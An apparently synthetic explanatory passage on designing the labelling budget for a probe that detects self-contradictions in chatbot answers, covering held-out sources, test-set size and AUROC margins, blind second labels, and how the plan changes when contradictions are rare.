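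She chooses the layer by holding out each of the five sources in turn, then trains the final probe on all 100 examples. Twenty examples per source is slightly more than the half-gain sizes that Checkervarty found for one kind of real conversation. Since her examples come in related groups of four, she should not assume the probe has reached its best performance.

She uses **80 labels for testing**. They go to answers that the chatbot wrote in normal use, 40 picked at random from each of two new sources, such as insurance policies and scientific abstracts. Because the chatbot wrote any contradictions in these answers itself, a probe that only recognises answers taken from another document should do badly on this test.

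About 20 of the 80 answers will contain a contradiction. If the AUROC is 0.8, its margin of error will be about 0.12, even if all the answers are independent. This is narrow enough to rule out guessing but not to distinguish 0.75 from 0.85. Moving 40 of these labels to training would widen the margin to about 0.18.

**Twenty labels go to second opinions.** Another person labels 20 randomly chosen test answers without seeing the first label or the probe's score. If the two labels often differ, the test labels are too unreliable to measure a good probe. Rechecking only the answers on which the probe and the first label disagree would be a mistake, because any correction would favour the probe.

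The plan has to change if contradictions are rare. If one answer in 1,000 contains a contradiction, a random sample of 80 answers has a 92 per cent chance of containing none. The researcher could add thousands of unchecked answers to the training set as negatives, since almost all of those labels would be correct. She could then run the probe on many more answers and use the 80 test judgements on those with the highest scores. This would show how often the probe is right about its highest-scoring answers, but not how many contradictions it misses.
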